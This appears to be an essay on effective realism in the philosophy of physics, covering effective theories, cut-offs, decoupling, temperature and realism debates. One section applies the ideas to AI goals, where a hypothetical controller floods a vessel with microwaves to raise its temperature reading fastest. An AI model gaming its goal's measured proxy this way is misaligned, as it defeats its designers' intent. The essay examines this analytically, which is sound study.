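# Effective realism and goals stated in concepts that hold only within a domain

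## What does it mean for a concept to hold only within a domain?

Effective realism is a view in the philosophy of physics about how far to trust a theory with known limits. Newton's theory of gravitation gives excellent predictions for planets and poor ones close to a black hole. An effective realist holds that such a theory is approximately true over the range of conditions where it works, and withholds belief beyond that range. Within the range, the effective realist trusts the entities in the theory as well as its predictions. The view took shape in debates about quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics. Rivat (2020) recounts in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations* that David Wallace, Porter Williams and James Fraser urged philosophers in these debates to stop reading each theory as if it were complete and final.

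Goals can have a similar problem. An artificial system that learns from data sorts the world into categories and quantities, and its designers may use these to state its goal, such as keeping a patient healthy or keeping a vessel at a steady temperature. The data support these concepts only under the conditions they cover. If the system acts under other conditions, it may be unclear what counts as meeting the goal. The philosophers just named write about theories, not the goals of machines, so any lesson for goals is an inference from their work and needs its own argument.

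### Effective theories and their domains

An effective theory describes the world well over a limited range of conditions, and physicists expect it to fail beyond that range. In *Scientific Theory and Possibility*, Baron, Le Bihan and Read build this idea from effective laws, which they define as regularities that hold in one domain and break down in another. A domain is a set of conditions, such as weak gravitational fields and speeds far below that of light. A theory's domain of validity is the range of conditions over which it gives accurate results. Baron and colleagues argue that scientists can determine this range from the theory's record of success, without waiting for a better theory.

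They also intend the idea to apply beyond physics. A rule about the breeding cycles of finches can be an effective law, and its domain depends partly on the taxon and its ecological niche. This breadth matters because the concepts a machine learns from data will often resemble "finch" more than "electron".

In physics, the edge of a theory's domain is often marked by a cut-off, the value of a single quantity, usually a length or an energy, at which physicists expect the theory to stop working. *Interpreting effective field theories* defines an effective field theory as a theory of how a system behaves at energies that are small compared with the cut-off. Behaviour at those energies hardly depends on what happens at much higher ones, so physicists can calculate it without knowing the high-energy details. Rivat reserves the name "effective theory" for theories whose equations contain such a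 limit, which lets physicists estimate the cut-off before any experiment reaches it. This excludes Newton's law of gravitation in its textbook form. Baron and colleagues use the term more loosely and include Newton's law. Their usage suits concepts in general, since most concepts don't indicate where they stop applying.

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with a position and a velocity, but for most purposes an engineer needs only the pressure, volume and temperature. An enormous number of molecular arrangements share the same three values, and the shorter description works only where the differences among those arrangements do not matter.

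### Temperature

Why does one number do so well for a gas? Put the gas in contact with a heat bath, that is, a much larger body at a fixed temperature T. Energy passes back and forth between the two, so the energy of the gas jitters around its average. Suzuki (2017), in *Energy fluctuation in canonical ensemble*, works out how large the jitter is. The variance of the energy equals kT²C, where k is Boltzmann's constant and C is the heat capacity of the gas. For N atoms of a monatomic ideal gas the average energy is (3/2)NkT and the heat capacity is (3/2)Nk. Dividing the variance by the square of the average leaves 2/(3N), so the typical relative deviation is

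√(2/(3N)).

For 10²² atoms, a bit less than half a litre of gas at room conditions, the deviation is about 1 part in 10¹¹. For 100 atoms it is about 8%. Keeping it below 1% requires roughly 6,700 atoms.

Puglisi, Sarracino and Vulpiani (2017), in *Temperature in and out of equilibrium*, insist that temperature does not fluctuate, even for a system of 100 atoms. It characterises the bath, and only the energy of the small system fluctuates. Their model thermometer is a box of N particles under a movable piston whose height indicates the temperature. By their formula, a single reading with 100 particles scatters by about 10%, and averaging 100 independent readings reduces the scatter to about 1%. Averaging therefore recovers the temperature of the bath, but it doesn't make that temperature a better guide to the energy the 100 atoms have at a given moment. For a large body, estimating that energy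 is one of the uses of temperature.

A system must meet conditions besides size to have a temperature. A pan of water on a stove has no single temperature, but physicists can divide it in thought into compartments, each big enough to hold a huge number of molecules and small enough to be uniform, and assign a temperature to each. This assumes local equilibrium. The zeroth law of thermodynamics states that two bodies in thermal equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other, which justifies speaking of *the* temperature they share. Geiß and Kroy (2019) explain in *Brownian Thermometry Beyond Equilibrium* that this law generally does not apply where local equilibrium fails. They imagine a system made of matter and electromagnetic radiation, with one thermometer sensitive to the matter and another to the radiation. The two thermometers agree in equilibrium but may disagree out of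 equilibrium, because energy then no longer has to spread evenly over the different parts of the system.

### Mass and momentum

Newtonian mechanics gives a body of mass m and velocity v the momentum mv, and total momentum stays constant as long as no net outside force acts. Relativity keeps the conservation law but changes the formula. As Lumen Learning's *Relativistic Momentum*, a teaching text, sets out, the conserved quantity is γmv, with

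γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 30 km/s, about the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the correction factor γ is 1 + 5 × 10⁻⁹. At half the speed of light it is 1.155. The same text works through the case of an electron at 98.5% of the speed of light, and there the true momentum is nearly six times the Newtonian value.

The Newtonian formula for momentum, mv, is at least slightly wrong at every speed above zero, so whether a speed lies inside the formula's domain depends on how much error one will accept. A tolerance of 1% allows speeds up to about 14% of the speed of light, while one part in a million allows only about 420 km/s. So a domain has a boundary only relative to a tolerance, and the tolerance depends on the purpose. An engineer aiming a spacecraft and one designing a particle accelerator can disagree about the domain of Newtonian momentum while agreeing on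 all the physics.

### Three ways for a concept to fail

For fast particles, the concept of momentum as mv becomes inaccurate but stays well defined. At half the speed of light, mv is about 13% smaller than the quantity that collisions conserve, and multiplying it by a known factor corrects the error.

The concept of temperature becomes ambiguous when matter and radiation are out of equilibrium. Several quantities could then be called "temperature", and each may be measurable to many decimal places. *The mesoscopic dynamics of thermodynamic systems* traces this kind of ambiguity to coarse-graining. It considers a system whose full description needs both the positions and the velocities of particles. Assigning a temperature to each position alone requires eliminating the velocities, and far from equilibrium the result depends on how this is done. Some philosophers find the same pattern in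 Newton's "mass". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in 1973 that the word partly refers to each of two quantities that relativity distinguishes.

Outside its domain, a concept can also fail to refer to anything. *Fundamentals of Nano-Thermodynamics* addresses how short a piece of material can be and still have a temperature of its own. It models the material as a chain of identical quantum units, each interacting with its neighbours, and calculates the smallest group of neighbouring units that can count as having the same temperature as the whole chain. For carbon nanotubes, the estimated minimum length is about 1 micrometre at room temperature and more than 1 millimetre at 10 kelvin. On this account, shorter segments have no temperature of their own.

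That last verdict depends on a convention. *Nano-Thermodynamics* adopts the rule that a part of a system has a local temperature if its energy distribution falls off exponentially, at a rate set by a single parameter. A physicist who accepted any suitable average of the energy as a temperature would find several candidates in the short segment and call the case ambiguous. So whether a concept counts as ambiguous or absent depends partly on how much of its old role we decide a quantity must still fill to keep the name.

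The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Inaccuracy can be fixed with a correction. When a concept is ambiguous, someone has to choose which quantity it means, and better instruments can't settle that choice because all the competing quantities can be known exactly. If the concept refers to nothing, neither remedy applies. A single concept can fail in all three ways. Temperature becomes a poor guide to energy in a gas of 100 atoms, could mean any of several quantities when matter and radiation fall out of equilibrium, and (on the strict convention) doesn't exist in a short enough piece of nanotube.

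### Realism and instrumentalism

Scientific realists hold that the best explanation of a theory's success in prediction is that the theory is approximately true, including what it implies about things nobody can observe. Instrumentalists regard a theory as a tool for prediction and see no need to believe in its unobservable entities. A theory that holds only within a domain is a problem for realists if belief has to be all or nothing. Bas van Fraassen, a critic of realism whom Baron and colleagues quote, wrote that to believe a theory is to believe that one of its models represents the world correctly "not just to some extent, but in all respects". By that standard, nobody should believe Newton's theory, or general relativity either, which physicists expect to break down at extremely high energies.

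Effective realism infers from a theory's success that the theory is true, but only within the domain where it succeeds. On this view, the gas in a jar really has a temperature, but the success of thermodynamics with jars of gas is no reason to think that every short stretch of nanotube has one. But Rivat and Grinbaum (2019) survey the debate in *Philosophical Foundations of Effective Field Theories* and conclude that effective field theories give no convincing reason to adopt a particular stance on realism, though they do help philosophers ask sensible questions about the domains that experiments can reach.

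### From theories to goals

An artificial system's world model is the representation it uses to predict what will happen, including the kinds of things it treats as existing. A learned concept is a category or quantity that the system acquired from data and uses in its world model. A goal is whatever ranks outcomes for the system. A goal written as a function is usually called a utility function or reward function.

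Suppose a controller has learned from a year of sensor data to regulate a large vessel of gas, and its goal ranks outcomes higher the closer the gas is to 300 kelvin. Under ordinary conditions, 301 kelvin clearly ranks above 310. If the concept of temperature becomes slightly inaccurate, most of the ranking stays the same, and only outcomes that were nearly tied might change order.

Ambiguity is a more serious problem. Suppose that in outcome A the matter in the vessel is at 300 kelvin and the radiation is at 900, while in outcome B both are at 400. A is better if the goal refers to the matter's temperature, but B is better if it refers to the radiation's. The two rankings agree on everything in the year of data, where matter and radiation always had the same temperature, so the data cannot determine which one is the controller's goal. If "temperature" refers to nothing in some outcome, the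 goal as stated does not rank that outcome against the others.

If a goal ranks outcomes using a concept, what ranking, if any, does it give where the concept fails? With a theory, we can always suspend belief. A system in operation has no exact counterpart to that, because switching off the heater also leads to some outcome.

The controller could end up outside the domain because external events change the conditions. For example, a seal may break and the gas leak away until only a few hundred atoms remain. The controller's own actions may also change the conditions. It might flood the vessel with microwaves because that is the fastest way to raise the reading, and so drive matter and radiation out of equilibrium. In the second case, the attempt to meet the goal destroys the conditions under which the goal made sense.

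The remaining route is for the system to replace its world model. With more data, the controller may come to represent the gas as individual atoms with positions and velocities, and "temperature" may no longer be among its variables, even though the gas itself has not changed. The designers stated the goal in terms of the old description, so someone or something has to work out what corresponds to it in the new one. This is easy for a large gas in equilibrium, because temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms, but nobody has such a formula for a concept like "healthy".

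In practice the routes can overlap. A controller that represents single atoms may also find ways to steer them individually, and so produce states of the gas that its designers never sampled when they chose the goal.

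## How can a theory show in advance where it will fail?

If the designers of the gas controller knew in advance where the concept of temperature stops applying, they could keep the controller away from that point. Physicists can sometimes locate such a limit for a law without testing the law near it, by measuring the small errors in the law's predictions well inside its domain and working out how fast those errors grow.

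### Building an effective law

Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, describes the construction from the standpoint of a physicist who has an old law and knows nothing about its successor. In outline, the physicist takes four steps:

1. Find the quantity along which the law may fail. Measurements may have turned up errors that grow with it, or the formula may give an absurd result, such as an infinite force at zero distance.
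2. Introduce a cut-off for that quantity, as a symbol with no number attached.
3. Add every correction term that depends on the ratio of the quantity to the cut-off and respects the law's principles, including its symmetries. (A symmetry is a change that makes no difference to the law, such as moving the whole experiment a mile to the east.) Each term gets its own unknown coefficient.
4. Fit the coefficients to measurements made where the law works well.

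At no stage does the physicist need to know what the cut-off stands for.

### Free fall

Galileo's law gives every body that falls near the ground the same constant acceleration g. The quantity that may cause trouble is the height z. With an unknown cut-off height z₀, the effective law is

acceleration = g(1 + a₁(z/z₀) + a₂(z/z₀)² + …), for z much smaller than z₀.

Galileo's law, taken strictly, rules out all these corrections because it makes the acceleration the same at every height. Rivat notes that physicists have to give up this symmetry once the data contradict it.

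Measurements at 10 km do contradict the theory that gravity is constant. Gravity there is about 0.31% weaker than at the ground, so the first correction, a₁(z/z₀), is about −0.0031. This measurement fixes only the ratio of a₁ to z₀, the length that sets the theory's limit. To estimate z₀ itself, the physicist has to assume a size for a₁. The usual assumption is that such coefficients have a magnitude close to 1, which puts z₀ at about 3,200 km. In Newton's theory, which the physicist hasn't seen, z₀ is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and a₁ is −2. The estimate from measurements at 10 km is therefore within a factor of two of the true length.

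The table shows what happens at the cut-off. It gives the acceleration as a fraction of its value at the ground, using the Earth's radius as z₀ and the coefficients that follow from Newton's law (−2, 3 and −4).

| Height | Constant g | One correction | Two corrections | Three corrections | Newton's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 | 0.99686 | 0.99687 | 0.99687 | 0.99687 |
| 1,000 km | 1 | 0.686 | 0.760 | 0.745 | 0.747 |
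| 6,371 km | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0.25 |

At a height of 1,000 km, each correction in the series improves the answer, but at one Earth radius each correction makes it worse. Nothing unusual happens to a body at that height, which accelerates at a quarter of g. Treating gravity as constant with a few adjustments no longer works there, and the series doesn't show what should replace that approach. Galileo thought of heaviness as a quality of the falling body, whereas Newton made it a relation between the body and the Earth, and the 10 km measurement doesn't support one view over the other.

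### Newton's law

Newton's law of gravitation has trouble at short distances, where the force grows without limit. For a body at distance r from the centre of a mass M, the effective law is

acceleration = −(GM/r²)(1 + b₁(r₀/r) + b₂(r₀/r)² + …), for r much larger than r₀.

The cut-off r₀ is the Schwarzschild radius, 2GM/c², the size to which one would have to compress the mass to make a black hole. For the Earth this is about 9 mm. At the Earth's surface the ratio r₀/r is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, so the corrections are too small to notice when dropping a stone. The formula GM/r² also fails just below the ground, because part of the Earth's mass then lies above the falling body. A law can have several limits, and a series in r₀/r shows only one of them.

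As Rivat pointed out in the earlier paper on infinite idealizations, this length can't be derived from the textbook law, because G and the two masses can't be combined into a quantity with units of distance without a speed, such as c. The infinite force at r = 0 may arouse suspicion, but a physicist can't use it to work out the distance at which the law might become unreliable.

Data can show roughly where Newton's law will fail. By the 1880s astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the law predicts. If the first correction term causes the whole discrepancy and b₁ is 1, r₀ for the Sun is about 9 km. That is roughly three times the Sun's Schwarzschild radius, which is about 3 km. Mercury never comes closer to the Sun than 46 million km, so the estimate required an extrapolation of more than ten-million-fold.

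Rivat argues that r₀ is a limit because physicists can't improve the formula there by adding more correction terms, even though the formula with a few corrections still gives a finite answer at any distance above zero. Far outside r₀, extra terms barely change the predictions. Near r₀, all the terms are about equally large, so no finite selection of them gives a good approximation. Fitting them all would take infinitely many measurements, which leaves the law unable to predict anything.

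### Why unknown physics hardly matters far from the cut-off

At a thousand times r₀, the first correction is of order one part in a thousand, the next one part in a million, and the next one part in a billion. A new theory of gravity might change the coefficients, but unless it makes some of them enormous it can't change this order. Rivat concludes that the leading terms are largely independent of whatever theory comes next. (Whether that also justifies belief in the entities those terms describe is a further question.)

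Physicists call this independence decoupling. An engineer relies on it when designing a steel bridge. The equations for elastic solids date from the nineteenth century and contain almost nothing about atoms. The atoms' effects enter through a few numbers, such as Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, and the engineer can measure these without knowing what steel is made of.

Particle physics has a theorem to this effect. According to *Emergence* (2025), Appelquist and Carazzone showed in 1975 that, for a wide class of theories, the effects of a heavy particle at low energies can be captured by changing the parameters of a theory that leaves the particle out. In *The Decoupling Theorem in Effective Scalar Field Theory*, Ball proves a version for two particles of very different mass, showing that a theory of the light particle alone can approximate the full theory as closely as one likes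 at energies below the heavy particle's mass.

McKenzie (2024), in *No grounds for effective theories*, considers a simple case in which a light field interacts with a heavy one of mass M. At energies E far below M, collisions cannot produce heavy particles. Averaging over everything the heavy field might do leaves a theory in which the light particles act directly on each other, with a strength that falls as 1/M², plus further terms in powers of E/M. At these energies, the world appears to contain only the light particles, although the heavy ones also exist.

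A real example is Enrico Fermi's theory of radioactive decay, in which four particles interact at a single point. *Aspects of Infrared Non-local Modifications of General Relativity* (2015) cites it as an effective theory whose larger successor contains the heavy W and Z particles. If the coefficient is taken to be 1, the strength of Fermi's interaction corresponds to a cut-off of about 290 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts). The W turned out to have a mass, M, of about 80 GeV. The energies, E, in ordinary radioactive decay are around a thousandth of a GeV, so Fermi could describe it without knowing about the W, because corrections of order (E/M)² are only a part or two in ten billion.

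The renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1970s, explains why this works so widely. Physicists start with a theory that covers processes up to some high energy. They average over the processes in the top half of the energy range and record the net effect as changes to the coefficients of the terms that describe the rest. Then they repeat the step with the remaining range. With every halving, some terms, called irrelevant, matter less to the remaining processes. Others, called relevant, matter more, and a few, called marginal, hardly change. A term proportional to the square of the energy loses three quarters of its influence at each halving, so ten halvings reduce its influence by a factor of about a million.

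Two theories that differ greatly at high energies can therefore have nearly the same short list of terms at low energies. They then differ mostly in the values of the relevant and marginal coefficients, which physicists have to measure anyway.

### When the coefficients are nowhere near 1

The estimates for gravity and for the W all rest on the assumption that an unknown coefficient is close to 1. Physicists call this assumption naturalness, and it has failed badly at least once, for the cosmological constant, which represents the energy of empty space. *Uncovering the effective spacetime* (2015) classes the constant as a relevant term that is highly sensitive to physics beyond the cut-off. With a cut-off near 10¹⁹ GeV, the natural guess for the energy density is about 10⁷⁶ GeV⁴, which *Aspects of Infrared Non-local Modifications of General Relativity* puts 123 orders of magnitude above the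 observed value. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) counts the constant as one of two major outstanding failures of naturalness, along with the mass of the Higgs particle.

There is dispute over exactly what failed here. *Uncovering the effective spacetime* holds that decoupling itself failed. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) points out that the framework of effective theories does not entail decoupling, because quantum corrections may be arbitrarily large. Appelquist and Carazzone's decoupling theorem also covers only certain kinds of theory.

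Others think physicists sought a number that the effective theory could never supply. *Links between gravity and dynamics of quantum liquids* considers liquids for which the underlying theory of atoms is known. The effective theory of sound waves in such a liquid can be used to estimate the energy of the liquid's lowest state, but the atomic calculation already includes that contribution, so adding it would count it twice. Epelbaum and Gegelia (2025), in *Vacuum energy in effective field theory of general relativity*, show that the cosmological constant can be chosen to make the vacuum energy zero at every order of approximation, and that the effective theory is consistent in flat spacetime only with this choice. *Cosmological Trans-Planckian Conjectures are not Effective* (2020) reports no clear example of decoupling failing in any calculation whose approximations are under control.

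This second view seems better supported, since in the liquids we can check the effective estimate against the right answer. But it gives little help to anyone who wants to estimate a cut-off. On either view, a guess about a coefficient was wrong by a factor of 10¹²³, and only an outside measurement revealed the error.

### No warning, or the wrong one

The method works only when there is a gap between the scales of interest and the scales left out. McKenzie notes that turbulent flow has no such gap. Eddies of every size pass energy to eddies of similar size, so any cut-off would separate eddies that strongly affect each other.

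A wrong assumption about symmetry removes the terms that would have shown where the theory fails. A follower of Galileo who insisted that gravity is the same at every height would write down no corrections and find no cut-off. A subtler mistake is possible with the Standard Model, the current theory of particles. Its main terms happen to conserve a quantity called baryon number, which prevents the proton from decaying. Anyone who took this conservation law as a basic principle would leave out the small terms that violate it. Most physicists regard the symmetry as an accident of neglecting those terms. According to McKenzie, they search for proton decay because they are convinced that the Standard Model is an effective theory, not because of any anomalous measurement.

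Phase transitions can make the estimate far too generous. Suppose an observer has studied water only between 20 °C and 90 °C. Its density falls by about 3.3% over those 70 degrees, so a first correction with a coefficient of 1 puts the cut-off about 2,100 degrees higher. Allowing for the curvature in the data reduces this to several hundred degrees. But water boils at 100 °C, where its density drops by a factor of about 1,600. Careful measurements of the liquid wouldn't help much, because the liquid has no special property at 100 °C and can even persist above that temperature for a while. Water boils because vapour has become more stable than liquid, and the observer has no data on vapour.

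A lack of separation between scales again causes trouble at the critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Density fluctuates at every length scale there, and the physicist Michael Berry observes that we never see a smooth continuum, however far back we stand.

Some effects do not appear in any term of the series. One example is a correction of size e^(−1/x), where x is the ratio of the quantity to the cut-off. Every coefficient in its expansion in powers of x around zero is zero, so a physicist who fits a₁, a₂ and a hundred more coefficients near x = 0 will find no trace of it. Yet the correction grows from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at x = 0.05 to about 14% at x = 0.5. The probability of quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, has this form, with Planck's constant in place of x.

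### Singular limits

A series of corrections also assumes that shrinking the corrections to zero leaves the old law. *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Robert Batterman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes regular limits, in which the newer theory's solutions smoothly approach the older theory's, from singular limits, in which they do not.

The method works well for relativistic momentum, which has a regular limit because its corrections to mv form a series in (v/c)². A physicist who found momentum 1% above mv at 14% of the speed of light, and set the first coefficient to 1, would put the cut-off at 1.4 times the speed of light, close to the true value of c.

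A quadratic equation from the same entry shows how a limit can be singular. For any ε above zero, the equation

εx² + x − 9 = 0

has two roots. At ε = 0 it has only one, x = 9. With ε = 0.001 the roots are about 8.92 and −1,009, and as ε shrinks the negative root runs off towards minus infinity. Someone who starts from x = 9 and adds corrections in powers of ε can find the root near 9 to any accuracy, and will never learn that there is another.

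Batterman's physical example is light. Ray optics should be what remains of wave optics as the wavelength goes to zero. But rays can bunch together along surfaces called caustics, where ray optics predicts infinite brightness. Raindrops focus sunlight in roughly this way to make a rainbow. In wave optics, the brightness at the simplest kind of caustic is finite and grows as the wavelength to the power −1/3, so dividing the wavelength by eight only doubles the peak brightness. No series in whole powers of the wavelength grows this way. A physicist can tell from the infinity that ray optics has failed on the caustic, but can't repair it there by adding corrections.

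Batterman goes further and argues that neither theory alone can fully explain the rainbow, though he acknowledges that this is not the standard view. *Emergence and singular limits* replies that a singular limit does not show that explanation fails, and gives the example of an oscillator whose behaviour the lower-level theory explains completely despite such a limit. This dispute is about what the newer theory can explain, so it makes no difference to someone who has only the older theory, for whom a singular limit is a problem in either case.

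### What the method needs

The gravity calculations worked because they met three requirements. Whether a trained neural network can meet them is a separate question.

- **A known parameter.** The physicist has to know which quantity to watch. Rivat expects a single energy to capture most of the limits of the Standard Model, but in less mathematical sciences it may take many parameters, including some that have no numerical scale. If a law fails along a quantity that nobody varied, a series in some other quantity won't reveal it.
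- **An ordered series of corrections.** There must be a rule that ranks the terms by size, so that a few of them suffice inside the domain, and some reason to think that the coefficients are of moderate size.
- **Data accurate enough to see the first correction.** At the top of a 100-metre tower, gravity is weaker than at the ground by only 31 parts in a million. An experimenter who can measure it to 1% will see no change, and can conclude only that z₀ is probably more than 10 km.

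## What does effective realism claim, and how does it answer its critics?

The leading terms of an effective theory hardly depend on the physics beyond its cut-off, so physicists can expect those terms to survive when the theory is replaced. Effective realists also believe that some of the things those terms describe are real. Their critics accept the calculations but deny that they justify this belief.

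### Williams against the Standard Account

Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, starts from what he calls the Standard Account, the usual way philosophers of physics interpret a theory. They ask what the world would be like if the theory were true in every respect. In doing so, they assume that the theory holds at every length scale, and they set aside other theories, including any that would explain where this one fails. They pay little attention to how physicists apply the theory. They mainly want to know which entities are fundamental, and they tend to look for these at the shortest distances.

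Everyone in the debate knows that quantum field theory fails at very short distances. Effective realists object that Standard interpreters set this knowledge aside and study what the theory implies about those same distances.

The approach also rules out the theories that physicists test. A theory meant to be true at every scale needs an exact mathematical formulation at every scale, and nobody has constructed one for interacting particles in four spacetime dimensions. Exact formulations exist in two or three dimensions, for theories that lack some of the symmetries the Standard Model depends on. A Standard interpreter therefore ends up using theories that can't describe our world to ask what a two- or three-dimensional world would be like.

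Williams instead asks what our world is approximately like, given that the theory is approximately true of it. To separate the trustworthy parts of a theory from the rest, he uses the philosopher William Wimsatt's test of robustness. Something is robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. The standard example is Jean Perrin's argument for molecules. In the early twentieth century, Perrin ran several quite different experiments that gave nearly the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. He concluded that the existence of molecules had become hard to deny.

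In quantum field theory, physicists can run a similar check by calculation. They move the cut-off, impose it by a different method, or add hypothetical particles beyond it, and then see what changes at long distances. An effective realist believes in what stays the same, because anything that varies with these arbitrary choices is probably a by-product of the mathematics.

### Sixteen particles for the price of one

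One way to impose a cut-off is to replace continuous spacetime with a lattice, a grid of evenly spaced points. This causes trouble for fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons and quarks. Nielsen and Ninomiya proved that a straightforward attempt to put one kind of fermion on a four-dimensional lattice produces 2⁴ = 16 kinds. Anyone who reads the resulting theory literally has to believe in 15 extra kinds of particle, known as mirror fermions.

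Doreen Fraser had raised a related difficulty in 2009. Read literally, a lattice theory implies that space itself is a grid. Nobody thinks quantum field theory shows this, so she judged such theories unfit for interpretation. Williams replies that the same argument could equally well show that the literal reading is at fault. With more careful lattice methods, the theory takes the form

S_lattice = S_continuum + aᵖ S_mirror,

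where S is the action, the expression that contains the theory's dynamics, and p is a positive number. The fermion that physicists wanted to describe appears in the first term, which doesn't involve the spacing a. The mirror fermions appear only in the second term. That term shrinks with the spacing and takes a different form in each lattice method, so the mirror fermions fail the robustness test.

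Symmetries can pass the test even when the lattice violates them. A lattice is unchanged only by rotations through multiples of 90 degrees, whereas relativity requires the laws to be unchanged by rotation through any angle. Suppose the lattice spacing is 10⁻³⁵ metres and the processes being studied span 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton. In the simple theory that Williams works through, the terms that violate relativity are then weaker by a factor of at least 10²⁰, so at the longer distance the theory obeys relativity for all practical purposes.

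### Protons as well as quarks

Besides removing entities, the test can add ones that a search for the fundamental level would leave out. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, describes quarks and the gluons that bind them. The interaction between quarks gets stronger with distance, and nobody can pull two of them more than about 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart. Beyond that distance, the strongly interacting things that experimenters prepare and detect are hadrons, such as protons, neutrons and pions.

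Williams argues that a list of what exists should include more than quarks and gluons. Physicists can't explain how atoms bind into molecules, or make sense of the sprays of particles in a collider, in terms of quarks and gluons alone. He grants that quarks best explain some properties of hadrons, such as their masses. But he thinks an interpretation that leaves hadrons out can't support the explanations physicists give with the theory.

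This argument assumes that an explanation has to be manageable for the people who use it. A critic could reply that an explanation in terms of quarks might be correct even if no human could follow it. The argument does show that we can't do physics without the concept of a proton. To conclude that protons exist, a realist also needs the usual premise that what our best explanations require probably exists.

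### Choosing what to trust before the next theory arrives

Many past scientific theories predicted well and later turned out to be false. Realists often respond by believing only the parts of a theory responsible for its success, a position known as selective realism. These parts are easy to pick out afterwards, by seeing which ones survived in the next theory. The philosopher Kyle Stanford challenged realists to say which parts of today's theories we can trust now.

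James Fraser (2018), in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism*, thinks that the renormalization group makes it possible to identify which parts of a theory in particle physics will survive. He prefers to settle this question one theory at a time, with whatever tools each theory provides, rather than offer a rule for every science. Some realists have proposed a general rule, for example that mathematical structure survives even when entities are discarded, but Stanford has pointed to cases in biology where the structure didn't survive either.

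His example is a family of theories about a single field φ. The field can interact with itself in infinitely many ways, represented by terms in φ⁴, φ⁶, φ⁸ and so on, each with its own strength. Even if these strengths differ greatly at the cut-off, only two parameters matter much at low energies: the mass of the field and the strength of the φ⁴ term. Fraser reports in *Towards a Realist View of Quantum Field Theory* that Joseph Polchinski proved this in 1984 for weak interactions, and that physicists believe something similar holds for realistic theories.

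Experiments have tested the Standard Model at energies up to about 10¹³ electronvolts. Its success there does not support any claim on which the theories in such a family disagree, since physicists could have used any of them. Fraser proposes that we believe what the theories have in common. His first candidates are correlation functions over distances much longer than the cut-off length. These functions describe how a field's values at well-separated points are related, and changing them changes the predicted outcomes of collisions.

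He compares the result to the equations for flowing water, which describe the bulk flow correctly even though they get the atomic structure wrong. He also thinks we are better placed than Newton, who could not tell which parts of his theory of gravity would last.

The renormalization group also helps justify an older method. From the 1940s, physicists obtained finite predictions by imposing a cut-off, redefining a few parameters to absorb the infinities, and then removing the cut-off. Their only apparent justification was that the method worked. Fraser argues that we can now see why it did. At an energy E far below the cut-off Λ, the cut-off affects predictions only through powers of E/Λ, so removing it changes them very little. If Λ is the Planck energy, about 10²⁸ electronvolts, then E/Λ at today's colliders is about 10⁻¹⁵. If this explanation is sound, it can satisfy a realist who wants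 a method's success to be explained by how the world is.

### Other theories, other tests

Most theories have no renormalization group, so philosophers who extended effective realism beyond particle physics kept its attitude but looked for other tests. Ladyman and Lorenzetti describe the main proposals in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism* before making their own.

James Fraser and Peter Vickers apply the idea to ordinary quantum mechanics, where physicists have several rival accounts of what the theory describes. In one, the wave function, which represents the state of a system, sometimes collapses at random to a definite outcome. In David Bohm's, particles always have definite positions and the wave function guides them. In Hugh Everett's, every outcome occurs in its own branch of the world. Fraser and Vickers recommend believing what all three accounts share. In each, the wave function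 encodes the physically possible states of a system and how they evolve, and contact with the surroundings suppresses interference between the alternatives, so that each observer in effect finds one outcome.

Katie Robertson and Alastair Wilson think we can keep treating an entity from a replaced scientific theory as real if we can restrict the old theory to a domain where it is correct and the entity still contributes to explanations that scientists accept. Space meets both conditions, even though relativity merges it with time. It then has the same standing as viruses and gases, which are also absent from fundamental physics.

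Ladyman and Lorenzetti think these proposals leave out what kind of thing the realist believes in. Their answer is modal structure, the structure of what can, must and would happen. Following earlier work by James Ladyman and Don Ross, they say that to exist is to be a real pattern. Roughly, a pattern is real if it supports predictions about new cases and describes something more compactly than a full list of the details. The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas plausibly qualify, since these three numbers are enough to predict what happens when someone compresses it.

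According to effective realism, existence is relative to scale. Mountains exist at the scale of kilometres but not at the scale of electrons. An abandoned theory can also have been right about a pattern. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, but the theory correctly grouped burning, respiration and the conversion of metals to powder by heat as processes of one kind, and treated the smelting of ore as the reverse.

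### Is gravity a force?

Juha Saatsi's 2022 paper "(In)effective realism?" objects that effective realists accept too much. It targets Matthias Egg's version, which holds that we should identify the entities of an effective theory by what they do. As Ladyman and Lorenzetti recount the objection, Newtonian gravitational forces do a great deal within the domain of Newton's theory, so Egg ought to believe in them. But general relativity implies that gravity isn't a force, so an effective realist who believes both theories seems to hold contradictory beliefs.

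Robertson and Wilson answer that the contradiction disappears once we restrict the older theory to its domain. Newton's theory and Einstein's then describe gravitation at different levels of abstraction. Ladyman and Lorenzetti say instead that the two theories are right at different energy scales, and that each kind of gravitation exists at its own scale.

Separate scales can't be the whole answer, because general relativity also applies where Newton's theory works. Newton's law describes the orbits of navigation satellites well, but engineers still have to correct the satellites' clocks by about 38 microseconds a day for relativistic effects. Both theories apply to the same satellite, so the question of whether a force acts on it remains.

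The structural part of their position does better, because the two theories agree closely on how the satellite accelerates and how its path would change if the Earth were heavier. A realist who believes in that pattern has no contradiction to explain. But on this view, "gravitational force" means less than most Newtonians took it to mean, and an effective realist has to accept that the picture that made a theory vivid may not survive.

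### Theories nobody has thought of

Laura Ruetsche, who is broadly sympathetic to effective realism, questioned in 2018 how widely its central result applies. The renormalization group shows that low-energy behaviour is insensitive to changes within a certain space of theories, but the theory that eventually replaces the Standard Model may lie outside that space. Physicists expect a theory of quantum gravity to replace quantum field theory itself, and they don't know whether the same methods will apply to it. Stanford's reading of history strengthens this worry, because if scientists have regularly failed to think of the alternatives that were later accepted, we should expect the next theory to be one that today's methods don't cover.

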